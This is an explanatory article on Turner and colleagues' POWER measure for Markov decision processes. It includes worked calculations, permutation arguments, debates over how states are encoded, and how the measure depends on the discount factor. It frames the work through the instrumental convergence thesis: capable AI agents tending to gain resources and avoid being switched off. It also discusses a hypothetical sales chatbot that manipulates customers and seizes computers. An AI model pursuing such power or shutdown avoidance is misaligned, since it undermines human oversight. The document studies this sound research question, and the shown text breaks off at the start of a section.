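# Measuring power as normalized average optimal value, and how the measure depends on the discount factor

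## Background: decision processes, discounting and power as ability

POWER, in capitals, is a number that measures how well placed an agent is to pursue goals in general, while "power" in lower case means the everyday idea. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, developed the measure with several co-authors from 2019 on. They wanted to examine mathematically the claim that a capable AI agent will tend to seek power whatever its goal, which people had mostly argued over in words. To find the POWER of a position, one takes a collection of possible goals, works out the best the agent could do on each from that position, averages the results and corrects for the passage of time using a discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. One position can have more POWER than another at a low discount factor and less at a high one.

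### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions in a world that may be partly random. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from an MDP without rewards, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every combination of state and action. The environment is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, and stochastic otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

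Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses Pac-Man as an illustration. The state is the whole game screen, which the agent can see, and an action is a move. The transition function covers everything the agent does not control, including the ghosts. In the post's Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent plays noughts, and the transition function includes the opponent, who replies to each move according to a fixed rule.

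A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Because there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies, and for any goal at least one policy does at least as well as every other.

In a terminal state, every action leads directly back to the same state, so an agent that enters it never leaves. In the Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent stays at the final board at every later time step and keeps receiving that board's reward. A state where the agent can stay but can also leave is not terminal. This distinction will matter because an agent that can leave still has a choice.

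The last component is the reward function, which represents the agent's goal. It assigns each state a number, which the agent receives on every step it spends in that state. Reward here depends only on the state, although many textbooks let it depend on the action too. Because the reward function is separate from the environment, one can change the goal while holding the environment fixed and see the effect.

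### Discounting and optimal value

Discounting is a way to add up the rewards an agent collects over an endless series of steps. It multiplies each reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. (Turner's papers call γ the discount rate.) At γ = 0.5, a reward on the next step counts for half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so a reward of r on every step from now on is worth r/(1−γ). The total weight also gives a rough idea of how far ahead the agent looks. It is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

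The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted sum that any policy can obtain from there:

optimal value of s = maximum over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here R is the reward function, s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through, and E is the average over any randomness in the transitions. The first term is the reward of the agent's current state, which no policy can change.

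A small example shows how the parts fit together. Take three states, x, y and z. At x the agent can stay or move to y. From y it can only go on to z, and z is terminal. Let the rewards be 0.5 at x, nothing at y and 0.9 at z. From x there are only two courses worth comparing, staying for good and leaving at once. With γ = 0.5, the agent that leaves gets

0.5 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.125 × 0.9) + … = 0.5 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.95

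while the agent that stays gets 0.5/(1−0.5) = 1. Staying is slightly better, and the optimal value of x is 1. Now raise γ to 0.9. Staying is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5, and leaving is worth 0.5 + 0 + (0.81 × 0.9)/0.1 = 7.79, so the optimal policy leaves, and the optimal value of x is 7.79. The switch comes at γ = 5/9. Below that point the empty step at y costs more than the better reward at z repays.

The two calculations use the same world and the same goal, so the change in discount factor alone reversed the best action. The optimal value also rose from 1 to 7.79, largely because a higher γ gives the future more total weight. Raw optimal values at different discount factors are therefore not on a common scale, and they usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

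The goal matters just as much. Suppose we swap the rewards at x and z, so that x has reward 0.9 and z has reward 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the optimal values are then as follows.

| State | Optimal value with 0.5 at x, 0.9 at z | Optimal value with 0.9 at x, 0.5 at z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 7.79 | 9.00 |
| y | 8.10 | 4.50 |
| z | 9.00 | 5.00 |

State z is the best and x the worst under the first reward function, while x is the best by a wide margin under the second. An agent at x can still move to z if z is better, losing only a little on the way, but an agent at z has to stay there whatever the reward. Most people would therefore say that the agent at x has more power, although this can't be seen from any single column of the table.

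### Power as the ability to achieve goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes one of the main disagreements about what power means. Some writers hold that power is always power over other people. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, and Robert Dahl as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. Others understand power as power to do something. Thomas Hobbes described a person's power as their present means to obtain some future good. Peter Morriss and, in later work, Steven Lukes call power a dispositional concept, meaning a potential that its holder may never use.

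Turner adopts the dispositional view. The blog post takes its wording from Faridun Sattarov's book *Power and Technology*, which describes power as a capacity, ability or potential to bring about relevant outcomes. Turner and colleagues simplify this to the ability to achieve a range of goals. This definition fits many ordinary judgements. Money gives a person power because it helps with many different projects. A person under physical restraint has little power because most projects are out of reach, and death removes nearly all of it. The definition also explains why the usefulness of resources depends on circumstances. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* points out that banknotes would be of little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

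Optimal value is a natural measure of one such ability. If a reward function represents a goal, the optimal value of a state is how well the agent could do on that goal from there. It is a maximum over everything the agent might do, so it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, just as money gives its owner power even when unspent. Averaging optimal value over many reward functions extends the measure from one goal to a range of goals. POWER is that average with the current reward subtracted and the result multiplied by (1−γ)/γ.

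The translation leaves out the agent's skill and limits which goals can be expressed. Optimal value assumes perfect planning, so a beginner and a grandmaster who face the same chess position have the same optimal value. Because reward depends only on the current state, a goal that depends on the past, such as having kept one's promises, can be expressed only if the state includes a record of what the agent promised and did.

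Power over others raises a harder problem, because an MDP has only one decision-maker. Other people can appear in it only as regularities in the transition function, as the opponent does in Tic-Tac-Toe. Being able to make them do things gives an agent more POWER only if it helps the agent reach states that some of the reward functions favour. That is reasonable if power over others is one kind of ability, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lukes and to Amy Allen. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that power over others and power as ability are different concepts, which a theory should not merge. If they are right, POWER measures only ability, which is arguably the less worrying of the two, since much of the concern about AI is that it might gain power over people.

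### The hypothesis and the history of the paper

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Turner's examples are agents that want paperclips, blue pixels on a webcam, or people to look happy. These goals have nothing in common, yet each agent would seem to do better if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Sceptics thought this argument attributed human psychology to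 machines. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that goes with it. Turner and colleagues set out to show that the argument needs no instinct. If agents do tend to pursue such aims, they reasoned, one can try to prove it from the structure of the environment and the assumption that the agent acts optimally.

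The first drafts, in 2019 and 2020, were titled "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power" and covered only deterministic environments with independent and identically distributed (IID) rewards. This means that each state's reward was drawn separately from the same distribution, for instance as a random number between 0 and 1. Turner conceded that realistic tasks do not have IID rewards but defended the assumption as a place to start. Without it, one could pick a distribution in which only one state ever carries any reward, and going to that state would be optimal no matter how few options it left open.

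The later version, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", which Turner and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021, is much more general. It allows stochastic environments and defines POWER for any bounded distribution over reward functions. "Bounded" means that rewards stay within fixed limits, which guarantees that the average exists. The distribution may put all its weight on one reward function, as when the agent's objective is known exactly. Unlike the final paper, the blog post follows the sixth draft, and its examples assume IID reward. Turner added a note in July 2021 saying that the theorems no longer require this assumption.

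Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the paper as a chapter and extends its results from optimal policies to a broader class of decision procedures. Turner has since become much more doubtful about what the early work implies. In May 2023 he added a notice to the top of the blog post, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He objected that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines how far this family of theorems supports the view that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

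Those doubts concern how people use the mathematics and don't affect the definition of POWER. How useful the definition is depends on some more basic questions. How does one calculate POWER, first in an environment small enough to solve by hand and then in a larger one? What does the number mean when the discount factor is close to 0 or close to 1? If one action leads to more POWER than another, is it also optimal for more reward functions?

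## Averaging optimal value over a distribution of rewards

The first step in calculating POWER is to find the average optimal value, the mean of a state's optimal value over a distribution of reward functions. With only a few reward functions, this is simple arithmetic. The earlier example had three states, x, y and z, and two reward functions. If the reward functions are equally likely and γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is about 8.4 at x, 6.3 at y and 7.0 at z, so x has the highest average, as intuition suggested.

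A continuous distribution contains infinitely many reward functions, so we can't solve the decision problem separately for each one. We can still compute the average exactly in small environments, because we can describe everything the agent could do without referring to rewards.

### Visit distributions

A policy's value depends only on how much discounted time it spends in each state. The policy's visit distribution lists these amounts for a given starting state. Starting from x, an agent that stays forever spends 1/(1−γ) at x and nothing elsewhere. An agent that leaves immediately spends 1 at x, γ at y and γ²/(1−γ) at z. Every visit distribution sums to 1/(1−γ). If the transitions are random, the entries are expected amounts.

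To get the value of a policy, multiply each entry by the reward of that state and add up the results. At γ = 0.5 the two lists are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.5). With rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0.9 they give 1 and 0.95, the same values as before. The optimal value is the larger of the two, and in general

optimal value of s under R = maximum over visit distributions f available at s of [ f(s₁)R(s₁) + f(s₂)R(s₂) + … ]

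where s₁, s₂ and so on now run through all the states of the environment. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, called these lists "possibilities", since each one describes a path through time that is open to the agent. They depend on the environment and the discount factor but not on the goal, so one can write them down once and use them for every reward function.

There are often fewer visit distributions than policies, because policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same visit distribution. One can also drop any visit distribution that is never strictly the best. Suppose an agent starts in the first of two states and can stay or move at each step. At γ = 0.5, staying in the first state gives (2, 0), moving to the second and staying there gives (1, 1), and alternating gives (4/3, 2/3). The third distribution is one third of the first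 plus two thirds of the second, so its value always lies between theirs. Turner compares it to taking half chocolate and half bananas, which can't be strictly better than taking only the one you prefer.

### Taking the maximum before the average

Average optimal value is now an expected maximum:

average optimal value of s = E[ maximum over f of ( f(s₁)R(s₁) + f(s₂)R(s₂) + … ) ]

The order of the two operations is essential. One finds the best visit distribution separately for each reward function, and averages only afterwards.

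Suppose an agent can move to one of two terminal states, left or right. Its goal is equally likely to give reward 1 to left and 0 to right, or the reverse. If the agent has to choose a state before knowing the goal, it gets an average reward of 0.5. If it knows the goal, it can move to the rewarded state and get 1 on every step after the move. The average of the maxima is therefore 1, compared with 0.5 for the maximum of the averages. The average of the maxima can never be smaller than the maximum of the averages, and the gap between them is the value of being able to fit the choice to the goal.

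Average optimal value therefore describes many imaginary agents, each knowing its own goal and pursuing it perfectly. A single agent unsure of its goal would have to choose one policy and would do worse. Turner also considers an agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random regardless of its reward function. Under IID reward, such an agent gets only the mean reward of a single state per step, no matter how many options it has.

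### How much each extra option adds

Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of n terminal states, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best reward is below t only if all n are, which has probability tⁿ. The mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral from 0 to 1 of the probability that it exceeds t. The mean best reward is therefore the integral of 1 − tⁿ, which is 1 − 1/(n+1), or n/(n+1).

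| Terminal states to choose from | Expected best reward | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

The score quickly levels off near 1 as outcomes are added. Going from one outcome to two adds more than going from ten to a thousand. An agent with 1,000 outcomes scores less than 1% higher than an agent with 100, since a hundred random outcomes will usually include one that is nearly perfect. In a large environment, very different amounts of choice can therefore get almost the same score. The shortfall from 1 shows these differences more clearly. With n outcomes it is 1/(n+1), so it falls about tenfold when the number of outcomes rises tenfold.

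### The waiting example

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* contains a small environment in which some options come later than others. From *start*, the agent can go to the terminal state *candy* or to *wait*. From *wait*, it must go to *chocolate* or *hug*, which are also terminal. All five states have independent uniform rewards.

There are four policies, since the agent has two choices at *start* and two at *wait*, but only three visit distributions from *start*. They all spend 1 at *start*, and the rest is as follows:

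- *candy*: γ/(1−γ) at *candy*
- *wait*, then *chocolate*: γ at *wait* and γ²/(1−γ) at *chocolate*
- *wait*, then *hug*: γ at *wait* and γ²/(1−γ) at *hug*

Write S for the reward at *start*, C for *candy*, W for *wait*, and M for the larger of the *chocolate* and *hug* rewards. An agent that waits will always go on to whichever of those two is better, so the optimal value at *start* is

S + maximum of [ γC/(1−γ) and γW + γ²M/(1−γ) ]

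Taking out the common factor γ/(1−γ) gives

S + γ/(1−γ) × max(C, X), where X = (1−γ)W + γM

The agent compares C with X, a weighted average of W, the reward for the waiting step, and M, the reward for what comes after it. Suppose C is 0.7, W is 0.2 and M is 0.9. At γ = 0.5, X is 0.55 and the agent should take the candy. At γ = 0.9, X is 0.83 and the agent should wait.

To average over all reward functions, first hold X fixed at some value x. With probability x, the candy reward is below x and the maximum is x. Otherwise the maximum is C, which is then spread evenly between x and 1. The expected maximum is x² + (1−x²)/2 = (1+x²)/2. Because C and X are independent, averaging over X gives

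E[max(C, X)] = (1 + E[X²])/2

Only the average of X² is missing. For a uniform reward, E[W] = 1/2 and E[W²] = 1/3. For the larger of two uniform rewards, E[M] = 2/3 and E[M²] = 1/2. Therefore

E[X²] = (1−γ)²/3 + 2γ(1−γ) × (1/2) × (2/3) + γ²/2 = 1/3 + γ²/6

and E[max(C, X)] = 2/3 + γ²/12. The reward at *start* averages 1/2, so the result is

average optimal value at *start* = 1/2 + γ/(1−γ) × (2/3 + γ²/12)

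An agent at *candy* receives the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the average optimal value is 1/(2(1−γ)). An agent at *wait* receives an average of 1/2 now and the better of two rewards at every later step. The better of the two averages 2/3, so the average optimal value is 1/2 + (2/3) × γ/(1−γ).

| Discount factor | E[max(C, X)] | Average optimal value at *start* | At *wait* | At *candy* |
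|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 7.11 | 6.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.748 | 74.59 | 66.50 | 50.00 |

The value at *start* grows more than sixtyfold down the table, almost entirely because of the factor γ/(1−γ), which the correction factors in POWER remove. The expected maximum stays between 2/3 and 3/4, which are the expected values of the largest of two and of three uniform rewards. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the same two figures for discount factors near 0 and near 1.

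The better route has to be picked for each goal before averaging. At γ = 0.9, C averages 0.5 and X averages 0.65. Averaging first and then picking the better route would give 0.65 instead of 0.734, because it ignores the goals for which candy is the best choice.

A change to the example shows that the expected maximum can fall even when more outcomes are possible. Suppose the agent can choose either *candy* or a coin toss that sends it straight to *chocolate* or *hug*. The value of the toss depends on the average of those two rewards. The expected square of that average is 7/24, so the formula above gives an expected maximum of 31/48, or about 0.646. This is lower than the 0.667 for a choice between *candy* and *chocolate*, even though three outcomes are now possible instead of two. An average of two rewards is very high less often than a single reward is, so the option to choose it over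 *candy* adds less value on average.

### Choosing the reward distribution

These numbers depend on the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. Suppose instead that each state has reward 1 with probability one in a million and otherwise 0. The expected best reward is then about 0.0001 with 100 terminal states to choose from and about 0.001 with 1,000. It grows nearly in proportion to the number of options, and starts to saturate only when there are hundreds of thousands of them.

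As long as rewards are IID, an agent choosing among terminal states on the next step is never worse off with more of them. The shape of the distribution can still change the ranking when options differ in timing. Turner compares a state from which the agent chooses between two terminal states on the next step with one from which it must wait a step and then choose among three. Under uniform rewards the average optimal values are

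choosing from two now: 1/2 + (2/3) × γ/(1−γ)

choosing from three later: (1+γ)/2 + (3/4) × γ²/(1−γ)

and the second is larger when γ is above 2/3. Turner remarks that the switch seems to come earlier for distributions with positive skew, in which most rewards are low and a few are high. The one-in-a-million rewards are an extreme case. For them the expected best of one, two and three draws is almost exactly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, which moves the switch to about 1/2. At γ = 0.6, then, two people who both assume IID reward could disagree about which state has more power.

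Turner's early drafts assumed IID reward to rule out distributions in which only one state ever carries any reward. If that state is *candy*, with a reward of 1, then at γ = 0.9 the average optimal value is 10 at *candy*, 9 at *start* and 0 at *wait*. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state's average can exceed 10, so *candy*, a dead end with no choices, has the most POWER possible. Even a modest chance of this reward function can reverse the ranking of *candy* and *wait*. Suppose it occurs with probability p, and otherwise the rewards are uniform as before. At γ = 0.9 the average is 10p + 5(1−p) at *candy* and 6.5(1−p) at *wait*, so *candy* has the higher average once p is above about 13%.

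Whether this is a defect depends on what the distribution is for. If it represents beliefs about one particular agent's goal, the result is correct, because an agent that wants only candy could not be better placed. But then POWER measures how well the position suits the agent's likely goals, which can be very different from the ability to achieve goals in general. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* uses the general sense when it describes judging a state from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function, and a distribution that favours *candy* from the outset does not represent that ignorance.

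### Comparing states across permutations

Restricting the measure to uniform IID reward would not reflect realistic goals. The later version of Turner's paper instead examines how a comparison between two states changes when the rewards are permuted. A permutation changes which state gets which reward, and applying every permutation to a distribution produces a set of distributions called its orbit. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, it has strictly more POWER under at least as many distributions as it has strictly less.

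The orbit of the "only candy" distribution has five members, one for each state that could hold the single reward. POWER leaves out the reward of the current state. *Candy* has more POWER than *wait* when the reward is at *candy*, and *wait* has more when the reward is at *chocolate* or *hug*. If the reward is at *start* or *wait*, an agent in *candy* or *wait* cannot collect it in the future, so the two states have equal POWER. *Wait* therefore has more POWER than *candy* under two members of the orbit and less under one, the original "only candy" distribution.

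The same thing happens with an ordinary reward function. Five different rewards can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. From the next step on, an agent at *wait* can receive the better of the rewards at *chocolate* and *hug*, while an agent at *candy* can receive only the reward at *candy*. *Candy* has the highest of these three rewards in a third of the assignments, so *wait* has less POWER than *candy* in 40 assignments and more in the other 80, at every discount factor.

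Turner's Proposition 6.6 generalizes this by comparing the visit distributions of two states, A and B, leaving out those that are never strictly best. If swapping some pairs of states turns all of B's remaining visit distributions into visit distributions of A, then A offers at least the options that B does. A then has at least as much POWER as B for most reward distributions, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. The proof uses the same swaps. If B has more POWER under some reward distribution, applying the swaps to the rewards produces another member of the orbit under which A has more. Two different distributions never produce the same partner, so the cases favouring B cannot outnumber those favouring A. If A also has a remaining visit distribution that matches none of B's after the swaps, the reverse claim fails for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1.

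The proposition does not cover *wait* and *candy* when γ is below 1. Every path from *wait* spends its first step at *wait* and the rest elsewhere, while an agent at *candy* never moves, so no swap of states makes their visit distributions match. Lemma E.46 in the same paper removes the current state before making the comparison. This leaves one permanent outcome for *candy* and two for *wait*, and swapping *candy* with *chocolate* matches *candy*'s outcome to one of *wait*'s.

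IID distributions are a special case because rearranging independent rewards from the same distribution changes nothing. The orbit therefore has only one member, and a claim "for most" distributions in it is a claim about that one distribution. The rule also doesn't produce an overall ranking. If A ranks above B for most distributions and B ranks above C for most, the two majorities may consist of different distributions, and Turner warns that the two orderings need not hold together in most distributions.

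A more serious limitation is that the comparison counts every permutation equally. Turner acknowledges in a footnote that people may be much more likely to specify some permutations than others. Randomly rearranging the scores in Pac-Man among all the possible screens would produce goals that no designer would write down. An online commenter on Turner's work, ofer, argued that statements about most reward functions would matter if an AI's reward function were drawn uniformly from all possible ones, which it isn't, and suggested giving simpler functions more weight. Turner accepts in the paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that one that avoids bad incentives may still be hard to find.

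The permutation argument shows that the advantage of *wait* isn't peculiar to uniform rewards, but it can't show that *wait* has more POWER under the particular distribution someone has in mind. That distribution should reflect any good evidence about the agent's goals, even if the dead end then has more POWER.

### Choosing how to describe the states

Because rewards are IID across states, average optimal value also depends on how the environment is divided into states. Suppose we model the same waiting example in more detail, splitting *hug* into ten states, one for each spot in the room. From *wait*, the agent can now choose among eleven terminal states. The expected best reward rises from 2/3 to 11/12, and at γ = 0.9 the average optimal value of *wait* rises from 6.50 to 8.75, although the room itself hasn't changed.

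The measure increases only if the agent can choose the spot. If the spot is random, the value of going for a hug depends on the average of ten rewards, which is rarely far from 1/2. The expected best reward at *wait* then falls to about 0.63. Adding detail therefore raises the measure when the agent controls what the detail describes, but can lower it when the agent doesn't.

The commenter ofer gave the example of a student who records each action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's text, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. This extra detail turns the environment into a tree that branches the same way everywhere, and under IID reward all its states have equal POWER.

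Turner answers in the blog post *MDPs are not subjective* that the modeller can't choose the states at will. An agent receives observations in one definite form, such as game screens or camera images, and sends actions in another. If its next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action, these two encodings and the task's dynamics determine the states. Splitting Pac-Man's "game over" screen into five googolplex states would make most reward functions favour dying immediately, but it would misdescribe the agent's encoding, which we can check.

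In the comments on another copy of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a commenter named Adam objected that this answer only moves the arbitrary choice to the encoding. One could build a Pac-Man agent that distinguishes only three situations: the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after. Staying alive would then bring no extra POWER. Turner agreed that no single encoding is correct and said that the aim is to make predictions about the agents people actually build. Turner also found it plausible that the choice makes little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it.

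The hardest case in that discussion is a sales chatbot. If its state consists of all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window, every state has equal POWER under IID reward. Ofer thought a capable enough chatbot might still manipulate the customer and take control of resources. Turner replied that the text-only model contains no resources, and nothing in it can expand or restrict the agent's ability to write. A model that included the wider world would give different POWER values. Ofer then suggested a state that recorded the position of every atom. If each string of text still led to a different state, POWER would again be equal everywhere, including in states where the chatbot had taken over the world's computers.

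Turner's answer works for a specific agent with a known encoding. For a general question, such as whether a company gains power by buying a competitor, no encoding exists until somebody chooses one. The choice of states is also hard to separate from the choice of rewards. If the ten versions of *hug* always share the same reward, the average optimal value of *wait* at γ = 0.9 goes back to 6.50, however finely the model divides the room. Giving them independent rewards assumes that an agent might care about the exact spot as much as about the difference between a hug and a bar of chocolate.

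## Removing the current reward and rescaling by the discount factor

Turner and colleagues find two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power. It counts the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their definition of POWER corrects both:

POWER of s = (1−γ)/γ × E[ optimal value of s − R(s) ]

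Here E is the average over the reward distribution, and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The subtraction removes the current reward, and the factor 1−γ keeps the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. Once the current reward is gone, every remaining reward is discounted by at least one factor of γ, and the division by γ corrects for this.

### The reason for each correction

Every visit distribution from s includes the initial visit to s, which happens before the agent makes its first choice. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for that visit. All policies receive this reward, so removing it doesn't affect which policy is best for any reward function. Rewards for later visits to s stay in the total.

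The remaining discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ) − 1, or γ/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying by 1−γ reduces the total to γ, which can't exceed 1.

Subtracting the current reward and multiplying by 1−γ leaves weights on future rewards that sum to only γ, so scores shrink toward 0 when γ is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state could score above 0.01 at γ = 0.01, whether the agent could choose between two outcomes or a thousand. The scores would be low only because even the next step's reward is discounted, not because the agent had fewer options. Dividing by γ makes the weights sum to 1 at every discount factor. The full factor (1−γ)/γ is therefore the reciprocal of the total weight left after the subtraction.

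Multiplying discounted reward by 1−γ is common practice. Montúfar and Rauh, in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, use this normalization to carry results about discounted reward over to average reward per step. For any fixed policy, the normalized total approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. Their total includes the current step, however. If we apply their normalization to average optimal value, we get a mixture:

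(1−γ) × average optimal value of s = (1−γ) × mean of R(s) + γ × POWER of s

At γ = 0.1, the current state's reward gets nine tenths of the weight in this mixture. To calculate POWER, we remove that part and scale up the rest.

### POWER as the value of the next state

The Bellman equation, a standard result about decision processes, relates the optimal value of a state to the optimal values of the states that can follow it:

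optimal value of s = R(s) + γ × max over actions of E[ optimal value of the next state ]

The E in this equation is the average over any randomness in the move. Now subtract R(s) from both sides and multiply by (1−γ)/γ. The γ in front of the maximum cancels, and averaging over reward functions leaves

POWER of s = average over R of { max over actions of E[ (1−γ) × optimal value of the next state ] }

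POWER therefore describes how well placed the agent will be one step from now if it takes the best action for its goal. The maximum is still taken separately for each reward function before averaging.

This form makes the waiting example easy to normalize. At *candy*, 1−γ times the optimal value is C, the candy reward. At *wait*, it is X, the weighted average of the waiting reward and the better of the two later rewards. So the POWER of *start* is the average of max(C, X), which we already know to be 2/3 + γ²/12. It is 0.688 at γ = 0.5, 0.734 at γ = 0.9 and 0.748 at γ = 0.99. Over the same range, the raw average rose from 1.19 to 74.59. The POWER of *wait* is 2/3 and the POWER of *candy* is 1/2, whatever the discount factor.

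The table shows the scores *start* would receive if we left out one of the corrections. The last column shows the score it would receive if we only multiplied by 1−γ.

| Discount factor | POWER of *start* | Without subtracting R(s) | Without multiplying by 1−γ | Without dividing by γ | Only multiplying by 1−γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.668 | 5.168 | 0.742 | 0.067 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 1.188 | 1.375 | 0.344 | 0.594 |
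| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.790 | 7.342 | 0.661 | 0.711 |
| 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 74.834 | 0.741 | 0.746 |

Leaving out the subtraction has little effect at γ = 0.99 but badly distorts the score at γ = 0.1, because dividing by γ then inflates the current reward, which was never discounted. The scores in the last column all look reasonable, so the problem with them is easier to miss. At γ = 0.1, *start* scores 0.517 and the dead end *candy* scores 0.500, although an agent at *start* can choose between two states on its next move. The scores are close because both consist mostly of the reward the agent is already getting.

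### A weighted average over future steps

The optimal value of the next state is itself a discounted sum, in which the reward on step t from now has weight γ^(t−1). After multiplication by 1−γ, the weights on steps 1, 2, 3 and so on are

(1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ², …

The weights on future rewards sum to (1−γ) × 1/(1−γ) = 1, so POWER is a weighted average of those rewards. Turner writes it in this form in his dissertation, multiplying the weight of each step by the average reward on that step when every agent follows an optimal policy for its own goal.

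| Discount factor | Weight on step 1 | Weight on step 2 | Weight on step 10 | Steps 1 to 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.039 | 0.651 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.096 |

POWER is a weighted average of rewards, so it is on the same scale as a single reward. A POWER of 0.7 means that an agent with a goal from this distribution can expect an average reward of 0.7 per step, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. In a terminal state the reward is the same on every step, so the weights make no difference and POWER is the mean reward.

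Since the weights are positive and sum to 1, we can also treat them as probabilities. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) does this to build a model that predicts future states without a fixed horizon. It considers a process that ends with probability 1−γ at each step. The number of steps until the process ends follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1−γ), and the state in which it ends has exactly the distribution given by the discount weights. POWER is then the expected reward at the step when the process ends, where the agent knows the probability of ending but not when it will happen. The mean of 1/(1−γ) steps is the same number that earlier gave a rough idea of how far ahead the agent looks.

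In the earlier case, the waiting reward was 0.2 and the later reward was 0.9. At γ = 0.5, an agent that waits has an even chance of stopping on the waiting step, so waiting was worth 0.55. At γ = 0.9, that chance is one in ten, so waiting was worth 0.83.

POWER counts states only from the next step onward. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) defines a similar distribution over states but starts it at the present step, with weights (1−γ), (1−γ)γ and so on for steps 0, 1 and onward. Those weights also sum to 1, but at γ = 0.5 they put half of the total on the state the agent is already in. That works for describing where a policy spends its time, but POWER is supposed to measure what the agent can still influence, which excludes the current state.

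The weighted average also makes it easy to work out the cost of a delay. Suppose an agent has to pass through a corridor of states, with no choices on the way, before it reaches a state s after k steps. Under uniform IID reward, the steps up to and including its arrival at s contribute the mean reward of 1/2, and the rest of the weight, γ^k, goes to what it can do from s:

POWER at the start of the corridor = (1−γ^k) × 1/2 + γ^k × POWER of s

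If s is *wait* and the corridor takes ten steps, the result is 0.500 at γ = 0.5, 0.558 at γ = 0.9 and 0.651 at γ = 0.99. The choice at the end is the same each time, but at γ = 0.5 it is discounted so heavily that the result is almost the same as for a dead end.

The rewards in the average come from following a complete policy, so the agent can't pick the best state separately for each step. Turner gives an example where the agent can move to either of two states and must then alternate between them forever. If it goes to the better one first, then with uniform rewards it can expect 2/3 on odd-numbered steps but only 1/3 on even-numbered steps, which is less than the mean reward of a state picked at random. The POWER of the initial state is (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ), or 0.556 at γ = 0.5 and 0.509 at γ = 0.9.

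An example from Turner and colleagues shows how later visits to the current state affect its POWER. An agent at a state called *home* can stay there or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must come straight back. It alternates between the two states if the neighbour has the higher reward, and otherwise stays at *home*. On odd-numbered steps it therefore gets the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, and on even-numbered steps it gets the *home* reward, which averages 1/2. The POWER of *home* is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which is between the 1/2 of a terminal state and the 2/3 of a state with a free choice between two permanent outcomes.

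### When normalization changes a comparison

At a fixed discount factor, (1−γ)/γ is the same positive number for every state, so multiplying by it doesn't change their ranking. If reward is IID across states, every state has the same mean reward, so subtracting the current reward doesn't change the ranking either. Average optimal value and POWER then rank the states identically.

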